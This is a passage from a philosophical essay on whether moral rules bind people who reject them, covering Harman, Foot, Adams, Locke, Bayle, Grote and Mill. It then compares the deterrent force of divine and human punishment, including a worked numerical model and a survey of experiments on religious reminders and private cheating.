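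Harman applies this only to what he calls inner judgments, which are judgments that a person ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. He imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to honour the "family" and despise everyone else, and who is assigned to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we argued with him, he would only laugh. Harman thinks it would misuse language to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt, because that implies he has a reason not to, and he has none. We can still call him a criminal, send the police after him, and say that the killing is wrong or that such things ought not to happen.

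Harman finds the same pattern in what people say about Hitler. "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak to him, while "Hitler was evil" does not. To show that the size of the crime doesn't explain this, he turns to Stalin. Someone with a favourable view of Stalin might believe that he ordered millions of deaths with great anguish because he thought the alternative was worse. It then sounds natural to say that Stalin ought not to have done it, because the Stalin of this story could have taken the objection seriously.

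The argument depends on the assumption that every reason a person has comes from his own goals, desires or intentions. Harman says he is assuming this against Kant and leaves its defence for another occasion, so a Kantian could reject the argument at that point.

Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, replies that telling the gangster he ought not to kill Ortcutt is pointless rather than meaningless. It is senseless to tell a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, but if someone told the gangster that he ought to get on with the job, he would understand and might be moved by it. If that sentence makes sense, its denial should too. Harman could answer that this "ought" refers to the family's code, under which the denial is meaningful but false. Lomasky's better example is a troubled Kantian who knows the gangster agreed to the killing and thinks promises should be kept. Telling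 the Kantian that the gangster ought not to kill Ortcutt makes sense and may change the Kantian's mind, though nobody expects the gangster to care.

Harman also has a positive argument, from a puzzle about harm and help. Most people think a doctor must not cut up a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, although she has a duty to save as many as she can. Harman explains this as the result of an unspoken bargain. Everyone gains from a rule against harming people, but the rich and strong would gain little from an equally strong rule of mutual aid, so the two sides settled on a weaker duty to help. Lomasky doubts that self-interested rich people would accept even a weak duty of charity. He also borrows an objection from Christopher New, who pointed out that a man who is strong but poor gains little from agreeing not to harm one who is rich but weak. Glaucon saw this problem earlier,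 when he said that someone able to do wrong safely would be mad to join the compact.

### An "ought" that gives no reason

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the English philosopher Philippa Foot showed how someone could say that a gangster ought not to kill without implying that he has any reason to stop. She begins with a traveller we have told to take a certain train. If we find out that he is going somewhere else, we take the advice back, but we don't take back a moral "should" when we find out that someone doesn't care about morality. Kant's followers treat this as a sign that moral requirements are categorical imperatives, which bind people regardless of what they want.

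Foot replies that etiquette passes the same test. The rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person still applies to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't withdraw the remark on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation there. Yet hardly anyone thinks these rules, by themselves, give the member a reason to comply.

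People often assert that morality is different because it gives everyone a reason to act, but Foot thinks they seldom explain how. In her view, a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He isn't necessarily irrational either, because irrational people defeat their own purposes and he may be achieving his. She suspects that talk of morality's "binding force" mostly reflects feelings that strict teaching has left in us. A person can feel that he has to do something when nothing is making him, just as he can feel as if he is falling without believing that he is moving downwards.

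Foot's comparison helps people who think morality is a convention, though she doesn't argue that it is one. If she is right, a rule can have authority over the amoralist, in the sense that it applies to him whatever he cares about. The comparison helps less with outsiders. Her club member belongs to the club until tomorrow, and the secretary wouldn't tell a passer-by that he was breaking the smoking-room rule. Defenders of convention can say that moral rules, unlike club rules, are about how everyone should behave. But a group can write a rule for everyone as easily as a rule for its members, and Murder, Incorporated could do it too. Since any group can create this sort of authority, something else has to distinguish a moral obligation from a house rule.

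### Duties that a society gets wrong

Adams presses this point with the example of Eichmann, who had a duty in the sociological sense to arrange the deportations. If obligations were whatever a group demands, his duty would have been as binding as anyone's. Adams concludes that a social theory of moral obligation needs some way to evaluate demands, and he doubts that a description of social practices can provide one. An individual's liking or disgust for a demand can't determine whether it is obligatory, because an official might feel no disgust at deporting people, and moral obligation is supposed to bind him too.

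Adams's second objection is that people have some real duties that no community, and perhaps no individual, demands of them. Harman mentions that people once considered infanticide acceptable. Imagine a passer-by in such a society who finds a baby left outside to die. Custom doesn't require him to pick it up, its parents don't want him to, and the baby is too young to demand anything. Most people today would say he ought to save it if he can.

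The French sociologist Émile Durkheim hoped to find a higher standard in society itself, which he treated as in some way both actual and ideal. Adams answers that "no actual human society is good enough for that".

### The reformer

A theory based on convention also has to explain how someone can be right to defy a convention. Harman imagines a society with hereditary slavery where everyone accepts slavery, including the slaves, but other principles they share imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that slaves are subhuman hides the contradiction. A woman who exposes the myth and helps slaves escape is following the deeper parts of the agreement, which her neighbours break. The encyclopedia article *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)* adds that on his view a moral demand can apply to someone who rejects it only out of ignorance, so the demand to free the slaves could apply even to owners who believe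 the myth.

In the second society, nothing in the shared morality counts against slavery. Harman accepts that, relative to that morality, it isn't true that the owners ought to free their slaves or that the slaves may disobey. We can call the society unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there, but he thinks it would be out of place to say that it was morally wrong of the owners to keep slaves. He considers such a society unlikely, because treating people differently according to their birth is arbitrary and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. But habit and the owners' desires may be stronger than that pressure, in which case the owners may have no reason to change until the slaves organise and threaten to rebel.

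Harman allows for a morality with only one member, like that of a pacifist who thinks it would be wrong for him to take part in killing but won't say that it is wrong of other people. A lone abolitionist in the second society could likewise say that it would be wrong of her to own slaves, and that slavery is a terrible thing. But surely she most wants to tell her neighbour that it is wrong of him to own them, and that judgment would rely on an agreement he has never joined. A successful rebellion might bring him into a new agreement, and the judgment would then apply to him. It seems odd that whether it applies should depend on how dangerous the slaves are. Harman notes that animals can't organise and threaten anybody, and the same is true of abandoned babies.

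On Harman's account, people are party to an agreement only for as long as they intend to keep it, so a slave who no longer intends to obey has left the agreement and owes her master nothing under it. This result is attractive, and a theory that bound people to every established rule could not produce it. But Harman's account also allows a gangster to leave an agreement, and owe nothing under it, once he no longer intends to keep it.

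### What an ideal community would demand

One reply to all these cases is that people are bound by what an ideal community would demand, even if no such community exists. An ideal community would not have required the deportations, and it would want the passer-by to save the baby. The abolitionist is following the rules of a better society than her own.

Adams has two objections. First, he doubts that there are any facts about what such a community would demand, partly because these would be facts about free choices nobody ever makes. A defender could rely only on the demands that any community deserving the name "ideal" would make, such as a ban on slavery, and leave matters like which side of the road to drive on to actual convention. This would make some duties uncertain but keep the clearest ones.

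Adams's other objection is that hypothetical demands motivate people weakly. Telling a traveller to remember that he is a guest works because he has actual hosts who expect something of him. Adams thinks guilt also needs actual people. Someone who breaks a principle he values may feel ashamed or degraded, but Adams denies that this is guilt if he has wronged nobody and there is nobody who might understandably be angry with him.

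Adams is probably right about motivation. An abolitionist risks prison because of what is happening to the slaves, and the imagined opinion of ideal people adds little to that motive. But Adams concedes that he cares about things closely connected with these hypothetical demands, which helps his opponents. An ideal community would forbid slavery because of what it does to slaves, and someone can care about that directly. The slaves are also real people who can be angry with their owner, or forgive him, whatever the rest of society thinks. However, this answer leaves the ideal community with little role in explaining morality. If it forbids slavery because slavery is already wrong, its demand doesn't explain why slavery is wrong. Socrates raises the same problem about the gods when he questions Euthyphro.

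The ideal-community standard could be true even if it motivates people only weakly. Adams counts weak motivation heavily against it because he expects a theory of obligation to explain why obligations move us. His own theory does better on motivation only with people who believe that God has actually made the demand.

### The amoralist and the outsider

Someone defending a convention to an amoralist can truthfully tell him that the rule applies to him and that his neighbours expect him to keep it, but she can't show that he is contradicting himself. If he is driving, she can add that keeping the rule is in his own interest, and that will probably be enough. In the wallet case, she can appeal to his reputation, which Hume thought concerns people more closely than anything else, but his reputation isn't at risk on an empty street.

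Foot doesn't find this especially alarming. She says the people of besieged Leningrad did not seem troubled by the thought that only their fellow citizens' loyalty stood between them and the Germans. She suggests that we might have less reason to fear defection if people saw themselves as volunteers fighting for liberty and justice. But Leningrad also had a secret police, so the city didn't depend on loyalty alone. Her suggestion also doesn't cover the amoralist, since he hasn't volunteered.

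A group can at least invite an outsider to join. Its members will leave his goods alone if he leaves theirs alone, and Hume's convention needs nothing more formal. The offer will tempt someone who has to live nearby, but a traveller passing through once, or New's strong, poor man, has less to gain from it. Harman says that people who refuse are outside the agreement and, in extreme cases, outlaws or enemies.

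The members may still not be free to do whatever they like to someone who rejects their agreement, because it can include rules about how to treat outlaws and enemies. An outsider can appeal to those rules without accepting them. Harman describes a spy whose friend has found him out. The spy admits that his friend, as a citizen, ought to turn him in, but hopes he won't. Similarly, Ortcutt's killer could remind the police that by their own standards they owe him a fair trial.

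## Do people fear God, or each other?

Telling an amoralist that a rule applies to him won't make him return someone's wallet, whether God or his neighbours made the rule, but a penalty might. For more than two thousand years, people have disagreed about whether penalties from gods or from other people keep order. Much of the argument is about how belief in divine punishment affects people, which doesn't depend on whether any god exists.

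### Gods for secret crimes

An early statement of the idea that fear of the gods was invented to prevent crime appears in a lost Greek play, in a speech by the legendary trickster Sisyphus. As *Critias and Atheism* (Sutton, 2009) summarises the speech, Sisyphus describes a time when human life was brutal and lawless. People then devised laws, which checked open violence but not secret crimes. Then, in the translation given by *Cosmos of the Ancients*, "a wise and clever man invented fear (of the gods) for mortals", and the secret crimes stopped. Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic who preserved the speech, attributed it to Critias, a brutal Athenian politician of the fifth century BCE, but *O mądrym mężu, który wymyślił bogów* (Skarbek-Kazanecki, 2025) questions that attribution. The speech may not express the playwright's own view, since a character delivers it.

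The clever man's invention would work even on someone wearing Gyges' ring, because he thinks the gods can see him when human enforcers can't. Under Bentham's condition, a person complies when G < C × P × D × S. The inventor raises people's confidence that an enforcer exists (C) and persuades them that it will catch them (P). The gods don't have to be real for this to work, but the invention has to stay secret, since anyone who believes Sisyphus no longer has a reason to fear the gods.

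The Chinese thinker Mo Di, known as Mozi ("Master Mo"), also lived in the fifth century BCE, and he sincerely believed what Sisyphus presents as a trick. In the Chinese Text Project's *On Ghosts III*, he says that bandits rob innocent travellers of their carts, horses and fur coats because people doubt whether ghosts and spirits exist and can punish the wicked. If everyone believed that they could, he argues, the world would not be in chaos. He adds that spirits are watching even in woods, valleys and solitary caves.

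Mozi also offers evidence. King Xuan of Zhou executed his innocent minister Du Bo. Before he died, Du Bo said that if the dead were conscious, he would let the king know within three years. In the third year, at noon and in front of thousands of attendants, he appeared in a chariot drawn by a white horse and shot the king through the heart. In another story, two ministers had been in a lawsuit for three years when their ruler made them swear to their cases over a lamb with its throat cut. Before the second man's statement was half read, the lamb got up and broke his leg.

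Penalties like these would deter almost anyone who expected them, because they come quickly, in public and in this life. But the tyrants Jie and Zhou, two of Mozi's grandest examples, fell to armies. Mozi says Heaven commissioned the commanders, but a sceptic could explain both defeats by the armies alone.

Seiwert writes in *Defending the Belief in the Existence of Gods and Spirits* that wars and social ills had made many of Mozi's contemporaries doubt that Heaven was just. If so, disorder was causing disbelief, and Mozi may have had the relationship at least partly backwards. His opponents also complained that sacrifices to the spirits wasted good food and wine. He replied that even if there were no spirits, a sacrifice would bring relatives and neighbours closer by gathering them to eat and drink. This is a sensible defence of sacrifice, but it gives people no reason to fear the spirits.

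The English philosopher John Locke, in *A Letter concerning Toleration* (1689), argued for tolerating a wide range of religious opinions but not atheism. He wrote that promises, covenants and oaths hold society together but "can have no hold upon an atheist", and that "the taking away of God, though but even in thought, dissolves all". He also thought that someone whose atheism destroys all religion can't claim toleration in the name of religion.

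Elsewhere in the *Letter*, Locke explains people's behaviour by how others treat them. He says that religious dissenters rebel because they are oppressed, and that people with black hair would become just as dangerous if the law denied them their neighbours' rights. He doesn't ask whether an atheist who had those rights might keep his promises so as not to lose his neighbours' trust.

### Locke's three laws

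Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, also from 1689, gives a reason to think that an atheist might. Locke says it would be pointless to make a rule for someone without the power to reward or punish him beyond the natural results of what he does. A hangover, for example, is not a legal penalty for drinking. Locke then distinguishes three kinds of law by which people judge actions.

- Divine law makes actions duties or sins. God enforces it with rewards and punishments "of infinite weight and duration" in another life.
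- Civil law makes them innocent or criminal. The state enforces it and can take away a person's life, liberty or goods.
- The law of opinion or reputation makes them virtues or vices. It has no legislature, and the people around us enforce it by praising and blaming.

Locke thought that most people seldom reflect seriously on God's penalties, and that many who do reflect on them expect to make their peace with him later. People also often flatter themselves that the magistrate won't catch them. But nobody who offends against the opinions of his own company escapes its dislike, and hardly one person in ten thousand is "stiff and insensible enough" to bear that dislike constantly. Locke concluded that most people govern themselves chiefly, if not solely, by reputation. *A burthen too heavy for humane sufferance* (Stuart-Buttle, 2017) takes its title from his description of living among people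 who always think ill of you.

In Bentham's terms, delay and the expectation of forgiveness weaken the threat of divine punishment, and the chance of escape weakens the threat of legal punishment. Other people's disapproval is milder than hell or hanging, but it is almost certain and starts at once. This only holds if people know what you did, and they wouldn't know if you kept a wallet you found on an empty street.

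The penalty also depends on whose opinion a person cares about. Locke writes of the company a person keeps and wants to please. For Harman's contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, that company is the "family", which would despise him for sparing Ortcutt. Locke expected opinion to agree with God's law on the main points, because people praise conduct that benefits them and even wrongdoers condemn their own faults in others. Stuart-Buttle thinks Locke became less hopeful about Christian societies, where magistrates had imposed religious opinions and reputation now led people astray.

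This is hard to reconcile with what Locke says about atheists. If reputation governs nearly everyone, it should also make an atheist keep his promises, at least those other people know about. Stuart-Buttle's reading removes part of the conflict. He holds that, for Locke, the desire for esteem can train people in good conduct, but a rule becomes a moral obligation only if God commands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy* also finds in Locke the view that moral rules oblige us because God is their author, though it finds a quite distinct position there too. An atheist might then act well without recognising what makes his promise binding. But the *Letter* claims that promises have no *hold* on him, which is a claim about his motives, and the *Essay* gives good reason to doubt it.

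### Decent atheists

In *Locke on Religious Toleration*, Goldie describes Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who lived in Rotterdam, as more inclusive than Locke. Bayle had caused a scandal by writing that some atheists behaved better than most idolaters. The city's Calvinist church cleared him on condition that he revise his *Dictionary*, and he defended himself in the *Clarifications* he added to it in 1702 (English edition, Bayle 2000).

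Bayle argued that the fear and love of God are only two of the motives people act on. They also want praise, fear disgrace, follow their temperaments and respond to the magistrate's rewards and punishments. Any of these motives can be stronger than religion, even in a sincere believer. Bayle describes a soldier who has given up everything for his faith. When somebody insults him over a trifle, he must either take revenge, which he believes offends God, or let people think him a coward. He can't rest until he has fought, although he may die in the act and go straight to hell.

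The soldier is a better example than an ordinary believer who sins, because his sacrifices show that he means what he professes. He is also risking his life, so both his religion and his instinct for self-preservation should hold him back, but his fear of looking like a coward outweighs them. Yet Bayle is describing a type of person, not a man he had met, and the example proves at most that the fear of disgrace *can* outweigh the fear of hell.

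Bayle relied on history for his evidence about atheists themselves. He set aside "practical atheists", who believe in God but live as if they didn't, and looked at people known to have denied God's existence in earnest. He counted Diagoras, Vanini and Spinoza among them. He publicly asked for examples of such people leading disordered lives, but nobody sent him any, and he says he couldn't find any himself. Nor had he read of any atheists among the many criminals who were executed, since ministers, he said, always found them ready enough to hope for paradise.

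The evidence about criminals is weak. Almost everyone in Bayle's Europe professed some religion, so almost everyone on the gallows would have too, and a man about to hang has reason to hope for heaven. The list of virtuous atheists consists largely of philosophers, whose education and habits might have made them respectable whatever they believed. Bayle admits that there must also have been debauched atheists whose names are lost. Still, a few honest atheists are enough to refute Locke's claim that promises have no hold on an atheist.

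Bayle thought that fear of the gods had some use. He suggested that providence restrains people by different means in different places. The Greeks, whom he considered inventive and pleasure-loving, needed superstitious terrors and many rituals to keep them out of trouble, whereas the Scythians had no money or luxuries and were content with what they had.

Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), accused Bayle of bad reasoning. He wrote that religion doesn't always restrain people, but neither do civil laws, and it would be absurd to conclude that either is no restraint. He also objected to long lists of the evils religion has caused, since anyone could make a similar list for monarchy or for republics.

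The reply is sound, but Bayle had claimed only that religion isn't always the *strongest* motive. Examples of believers who sinned can't show how many others would have sinned without their belief. Neither man could compare similar people with and without a fear of God, which modern experimenters have tried to do.

Montesquieu thought religion would be worth having for princes even if it did nothing for their subjects, because it is the only thing that restrains people who do not fear human laws. He compared a prince who loves and fears religion to a lion that yields to the hand that strokes it, and one with no religion to a beast that feels its freedom only when it tears its prey apart. A ruler whom no human can punish is in much the same position as the wearer of Glaucon's ring, and a divine threat, even a weak one, may be the only one he faces. But Montesquieu doesn't show that pious princes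 behaved better, and bishops may be quick to forgive a prince who appoints them.

### Oaths, duels and sex

*Analysis of the Influence of Natural Religion on the Temporal Happiness of Mankind* appeared in 1822 under the name Philip Beauchamp. The real author was George Grote, a young banker who later became a historian of Greece and who worked from more than 1,500 manuscripts that Bentham had sent him. In *Bentham, Mill, Grote, and An Analysis of the Influence of Natural Religion*, Fuller (2008) compared the book with the manuscripts and concluded that the two men had different aims. She thinks it misleading to call Bentham the author.

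Grote, in *Efficiency of super-human Inducements to produce temporal Evil*, measures every hope or fear by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness. Like Bentham, he thinks a distant or doubtful threat has to be larger to have the same effect. Punishment after death is about as distant as a punishment can be. It is also uncertain, because God will judge a whole life at once, and nobody keeps an exact account of their own good and bad deeds. Grote says people overestimate how good their record is and exaggerate even more how much they will improve, much as they make splendid plans for the coming year.

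Grote uses death to show the effect of delay alone. A person facing immediate death can hardly think of anything else, but if death is a few years away, he neglects even to provide for his family, though he knows it will come. Grote infers that a remote and avoidable penalty must have almost no effect. He also thinks it frightens people at the wrong time. Someone strongly tempted to do wrong isn't thinking about hell, while someone ill or dying thinks about it constantly but is unable to rob anyone.

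Testing whether divine penalties have any force of their own requires cases where religion and public opinion disagree. Grote's *Proof of the Inefficiency of super-human Inducements* therefore turns to revealed religion, whose written rules stay the same when opinion changes. John Stuart Mill, who had read the *Analysis* as a teenager, took up the argument in his essay "Utility of Religion", where he discusses oaths, duelling and sexual conduct. In a passage of his *Autobiography* reprinted in *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, he says that few books had affected him more than the *Analysis*, though he later thought many of its arguments weak.

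**Oaths.** Every student entering Oxford swore to obey the university's statutes, a set of rules from Archbishop Laud's time, two centuries earlier. According to Grote, not even the most scrupulous believers gave the oath another thought, although keeping some of the rules would have cost them almost nothing. Mill adds that otherwise honest people swore daily to false statements at the custom-house, while taking oaths in court seriously. The religious duty was the same, so he reports the conclusion that public opinion made the difference. (So, perhaps, did the law against perjury.)

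Jurors also broke their oaths when they thought a death sentence too harsh for a theft, finding that the thief had taken less than forty shillings' worth, whatever the evidence. Grote attributes this to public opinion, but a juror might equally have thought that God would rather he lied than helped to hang someone for stealing.

Mill objected to the university example because the students regarded the oath as a formality and didn't expect God to punish them for breaking it, so their conduct can't show how people respond to divine punishment when they do expect it. He thought it showed instead that when public opinion stops enforcing a duty, people stop believing that God enforces it. This is a fair correction, and it makes the two sanctions harder to separate, because people partly learn from their neighbours which sins to expect God to punish.

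Religion and prudence both forbade duels, but men who accepted that duelling was a sin fought anyway to avoid humiliation. Bayle's soldier was in this position. Grote added that a man who refused got no credit for piety, because everyone assumed he was afraid. Mill thought duelling a better test than the oaths, since most duellists believed they were offending God and relied on his mercy.

**Sexual conduct.** Christianity condemned sex outside marriage equally in men and women. Public opinion hardly punished men for it, and Mill says they had very little scruple about it. Opinion punished women severely, and they mostly complied. This is the best test of the three because the religious rule was the same for both sexes while the human penalty differed. But women also risked pregnancy and usually depended on others for money, so opinion was not the only difference between them and men. Neither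 Grote nor Mill counted cases, and both relied on what their readers would recognise.

### What religion had borrowed

Mill concluded that people had credited religion with the force of three other things because nearly every society had taught its morals as religion. The first is authority, by which he meant our tendency to believe whatever everybody around us believes. The second is early education, which shapes feelings before a child can question them. To a small child, he said, God's commands are nothing more than its parents' commands. The third is public opinion, which includes the love of praise, the fear of shame, and everything other people can do to someone they despise, from refusing his company to ruining his livelihood.

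Mill's main example is Sparta, which kept up an extraordinarily demanding way of life for centuries. The Spartans had the same gods as other Greeks, so Mill thought the gods couldn't explain the difference, and he attributed it to education and devotion to the state. The comparison is clever but a little hasty, because people can worship the same gods with very different degrees of seriousness. According to Herodotus, the Spartans missed the battle of Marathon because their law forbade them to march before the full moon.

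Mill allowed that fear of the gods was once powerful. A man who firmly believed he would drop dead if he violated a sanctuary took care not to do it. But as soon as somebody dared to and survived, "the spell was broken". Mill thought such experiences helped move divine punishment into the next life, where nobody can see that it failed to happen. Mozi's ghosts would enforce morality very well for as long as they kept appearing. The threat of hell can't be disproved by experience, but it has to deter people long before the punishment would happen.

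Mill and Grote disagree about how much people fear divine punishment when death is near. Grote says that terror of the next life torments the dying. Mill says that almost everyone who hasn't committed some enormous crime dies without any unease about it, and he takes this as proof that people never really feared eternal punishment. If Mill is right, delay can't be the main reason the threat is weak, since there is no delay left on a deathbed. The expectation of mercy would have to explain more of the threat's weakness.

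Some believers do what their religion asks even when nobody will praise them for it. Grote explains a monk's solitary penance by the desire for esteem, arguing that people first want praise and then want to deserve it. That is a plausible account of how people internalise a rule. But if Grote can trace even unseen penance to the wish for a good name, it is hard to imagine what behaviour he would accept as evidence that people fear God. Mill is more careful about martyrs. He attributes their courage to devotion to an idea, not to public opinion or the hope of heaven, and thinks we can learn little from it about how people resist everyday temptations.

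Religion may also influence opinion even if its own penalties are weak. Mill says religion had often determined which acts people praised and blamed, and that ancient peoples would probably not have accepted moral rules from any other source. He thought people could now keep those rules without the supernatural beliefs. Matz (2000), in *The Utility of Religious Illusion*, replies that the hope of ultimate justice may do good without corrupting anyone's reasoning or morals. Mill himself defended hope in an afterlife in a different essay. Such hope could comfort honest people, but it is unlikely to deter theft.

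None of this shows that human penalties prevent the secret crimes that the clever man in *Sisyphus* wanted to stop. Grote argues that a fear of God too weak to inconvenience an Oxford student won't stop a secret criminal, and he may be right. But he also concedes that a man who expects to escape detection will ignore public opinion. He adds that human laws can cover all open crimes, but that doesn't address the secret ones. Fear of disgrace can even lead to murder. Mill mentions the many murderers who killed only to silence a witness to some shameful secret.

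### Putting numbers on the two threats

Suppose a man could gain 100 by stealing and faces either a divine penalty of 10,000 or a human one of 400. The numbers are invented but based on the reasons Locke, Grote and Mill gave.

| | Divine penalty | Human penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the enforcer exists (C) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Chance that it punishes him (P) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Discount for delay (D) | 0.13 | 0.9 |
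| Severity (S) | 10,000 | 400 |
| **Weight (C × P × D × S)** | **52** | **180** |

The man is fairly sure that God exists and sees everything, but he puts the probability of divine punishment, P, at only 0.05 because he expects his good deeds, his later repentance or God's mercy to save him. He also discounts a penalty by 5% for each year of delay, so the divine penalty, forty years away, keeps about 13% of its force (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13), while the human penalty, two years away, keeps about 90%. The divine penalty is twenty-five times as severe as the human one, but after these adjustments it comes to only 52, while the human penalty comes to 180. He stands to gain 100, so only the human penalty deters him.

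With the other factors unchanged, the divine penalty would have to exceed about 19,200 to outweigh the gain. A fine of only 130 would also outweigh it if the god always imposed it on the spot, since 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 130 = 104. Grote makes the same point about human punishment when he says that a small pain that is quick and certain restrains people better than a terrible death.

The result depends heavily on how likely the man is to be caught. On an empty street, his P for human enforcers might fall to 0.05. The human penalty would then weigh only 18, against 52 for the divine one. If the two add up, they come to 70, which is still too little to stop him from taking the 100. But together they would stop him from taking a wallet worth 60, which neither could do alone. This supports Montesquieu, because a threat that usually fails by itself can still prevent some thefts. It may matter most where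 the police are absent, provided that believers give it a weight like 52. The Oxford students seem to have given it about zero.

### Why doesn't an endless penalty deter everyone?

Under Bentham's condition, an endless penalty should deter anyone who believes in it even faintly, yet some believers still steal. Expecting forgiveness doesn't fully explain this, because someone who plans to repent might die before doing so, and even a tiny chance of endless punishment would outweigh any gain from the theft.

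Part of the explanation may be that an endless penalty does not feel infinite. Grote argued that we form our idea of pain from pains we have had, so no imagined torment can affect us more than the worst sensation we know. He thought that anyone who felt the threat in proportion to its description would go mad, like a man who can never stop thinking about an upcoming operation. Since most believers are sane and reasonably cheerful, they must be acting as if the penalty were finite in severity, even if they profess otherwise.

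Discounting has a similar effect. If a man counts each year of torment as 500 and discounts later years by 5% a year, an eternity of it adds up to 500 ÷ 0.05 = 10,000. The table's penalty of 10,000 could therefore already represent an everlasting hell, as valued by someone who cares less about each successive year. Discounting one's own agony this way would be irrational, or at least very unwise, but people who neglect to make a will seem to do something similar.

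Mill's explanation is that the size of the penalty makes it hard to believe. Even the worst criminal can hardly think that anything he did in a short life deserves endless torture, so he concludes that God won't inflict it on him. The probability he assigns to the penalty (P) therefore falls as its severity (S) rises. If a man gives a penalty of 10,000 one chance in 20, and a penalty of 1,000,000 one chance in 2,000, the two threats are equally strong, since P × S is 500 for both. Mill says that hardly anybody, apart from "a hypochondriac here and there", believes himself to be in very serious danger of such a punishment. But even a slight danger of a strictly infinite penalty would outweigh any gain, so Mill's explanation accounts for a theft only if the thief puts his own chance of punishment at exactly zero.

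The person who takes the money may also never weigh it against the threat of hell. Grote says that temptation so absorbs a person that even an immediate danger may fail to stop him. Making hell worse would not deter such a weak-willed person, because he isn't thinking about hell when he takes the money.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If delay is the main problem, believers should become more honest as they get older and the penalty gets closer. If believers are counting on mercy, those who think of God as punishing should behave better than those who think of him as forgiving, even if both are equally sure he exists. If temptation makes people forget the penalty, reminding them of God just before they decide should help.

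## What do experiments show about belief in punishing gods?

Sisyphus claimed that fear of the gods put an end to secret crimes. Psychologists and anthropologists now test a similar claim, the supernatural punishment hypothesis. In its simplest form, it holds that people behave better, even where no human could catch them, if they think a god or spirit watches them and punishes wrongdoing. Bourrat and Viciana (2016), in *Supernatural Beliefs and the Evolution of Cooperation*, define supernatural punishment broadly enough to include hell, whether or not a god sends anyone there.

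Many researchers also make a historical claim about belief in punishing gods. Ylikoski (2017), in *Moral Gods and the Origins of Human Cooperation*, distinguishes two versions of it. In the early version, our ancestors gained from fearing imaginary punishers because the fear kept them from selfish acts that real neighbours would have punished. In the late version, groups that believed in watchful gods cooperated on a larger scale after the invention of agriculture and outgrew their rivals. Both versions depend on the belief changing how people behave, which experimenters can test on people today.

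### Reminding people of God

Some experimenters remind people of God just before they make a decision. In *God Is Watching You*, Shariff and Norenzayan (2007) gave 50 students in Vancouver ten one-dollar coins each and let them decide, alone in a room, how many to leave for a stranger who would never learn who they were. (Economists call this the dictator game, because the stranger has no say.) Half the students had first unscrambled ten short sentences, five of which included a religious word ("spirit", "divine", "God", "sacred" or "prophet"). These students left $4.22 on average, while those who had done no puzzle left $1.84.

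A second experiment split 75 adults into three groups. Those who unscrambled neutral sentences left an average of $2.56, and those whose sentences contained religious words left $4.56. The third group, whose sentences contained the words "civic", "jury", "court", "police" and "contract", left $4.44. The civic and legal words had about the same effect as the religious ones, which makes sense if both work by suggesting that somebody may be watching.

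Ylikoski's simpler explanation is that people associate both God and the law with good behaviour, so either set of words may bring good behaviour to mind without any thought of punishment. This fits the first experiment, where atheists also gave more, although the effect on atheists disappeared in the second, which defined atheism more strictly. It also fits the words used, since "civic" and "contract" are hardly threatening. Yilmaz and Bahçekapili (2016) came to the opposite conclusion in *Supernatural and secular monitors promote human cooperation only if they remind of punishment*.

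It is also possible that a few words in a puzzle have no effect. Gomes and McCullough (2015) registered their methods in advance, repeated the experiment with 650 people, and found no increase in giving. *Religious Priming*, a review by Shariff and other researchers, pooled 93 studies of religious reminders and put the average effect at 0.40 standard deviations, or 0.29 after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. The reminders had practically no effect on non-believers. Van Elk and colleagues (2015) then applied two other corrections to the same studies and still found an effect with only one of them. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (2018), another replication attempt, described the question as unsettled.

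Ruberto (2024), in *Divine Prosociality*, pooled 19 dictator-game experiments with religious reminders and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. One standard deviation in these games is roughly a quarter of the money, so the reminders raised giving by about 60 cents out of ten dollars. Shariff and Norenzayan had found differences of $2.38 and $2.00. The results of the pooled experiments also varied far more than chance would explain.

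More direct reminders of God have worked better. *Thinking about God encourages intergroup prosociality even when conflict is salient* describes recent preregistered experiments in Fiji with 324 indigenous Christians and 280 Hindus of Indian descent. The participants divided real money between themselves and a member of the other group, and in some rounds the researchers asked them to think about what God would prefer. They gave more in those rounds, even when they had just been reflecting on the conflict between the two groups. But they may have been acting from love of God, as Adams would expect, or doing what the experimenter seemed to want, rather than acting from fear of punishment.

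An open reminder of God probably makes believers somewhat more generous, while hidden words probably do little or nothing. The question is still open, and a team at Charles University and CERGE-EI in Prague registered another trial, *Religion and social behavior*, in January 2026.

### Cheating in private

Generosity is only loosely related to keeping a rule, since a person who keeps all ten dollars in a dictator game doesn't break a promise or take another person's property. A few early experimenters studied cheating instead. Shariff and Norenzayan describe an experiment in which some students heard, in passing, that someone had seen the ghost of a dead graduate student in the testing room. These students cheated less on a computer task than students who had heard nothing about a ghost. Ylikoski objects that nobody expects such a ghost to punish anyone, so the result is at most evidence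 about feeling watched.

Later researchers went to villages around the world with a game in which players can secretly break the rule. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) describes the game. A player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die that comes up either black or white. One cup is for the player, and the other is for a stranger of the same religion who lives far away. For each coin, the player silently picks a cup and then rolls the die. If it comes up black, the coin should go into the cup he picked, and if it comes up white, into the other one. Since only the player knows which cup he picked, he can fill his own and claim to have followed the rule.

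An honest player ends up with about 15 coins on average, but about one in twenty will get 20 or more by luck, so nobody can fairly accuse a person of cheating for doing so. However, luck alone would almost never give 60 villagers an average of 18 coins each. The experimenter can therefore estimate how much a group cheats without catching any individual cheat. The game is a fair imitation of Gyges' ring, although the stakes are small, since all the games together were worth about a day's wage.

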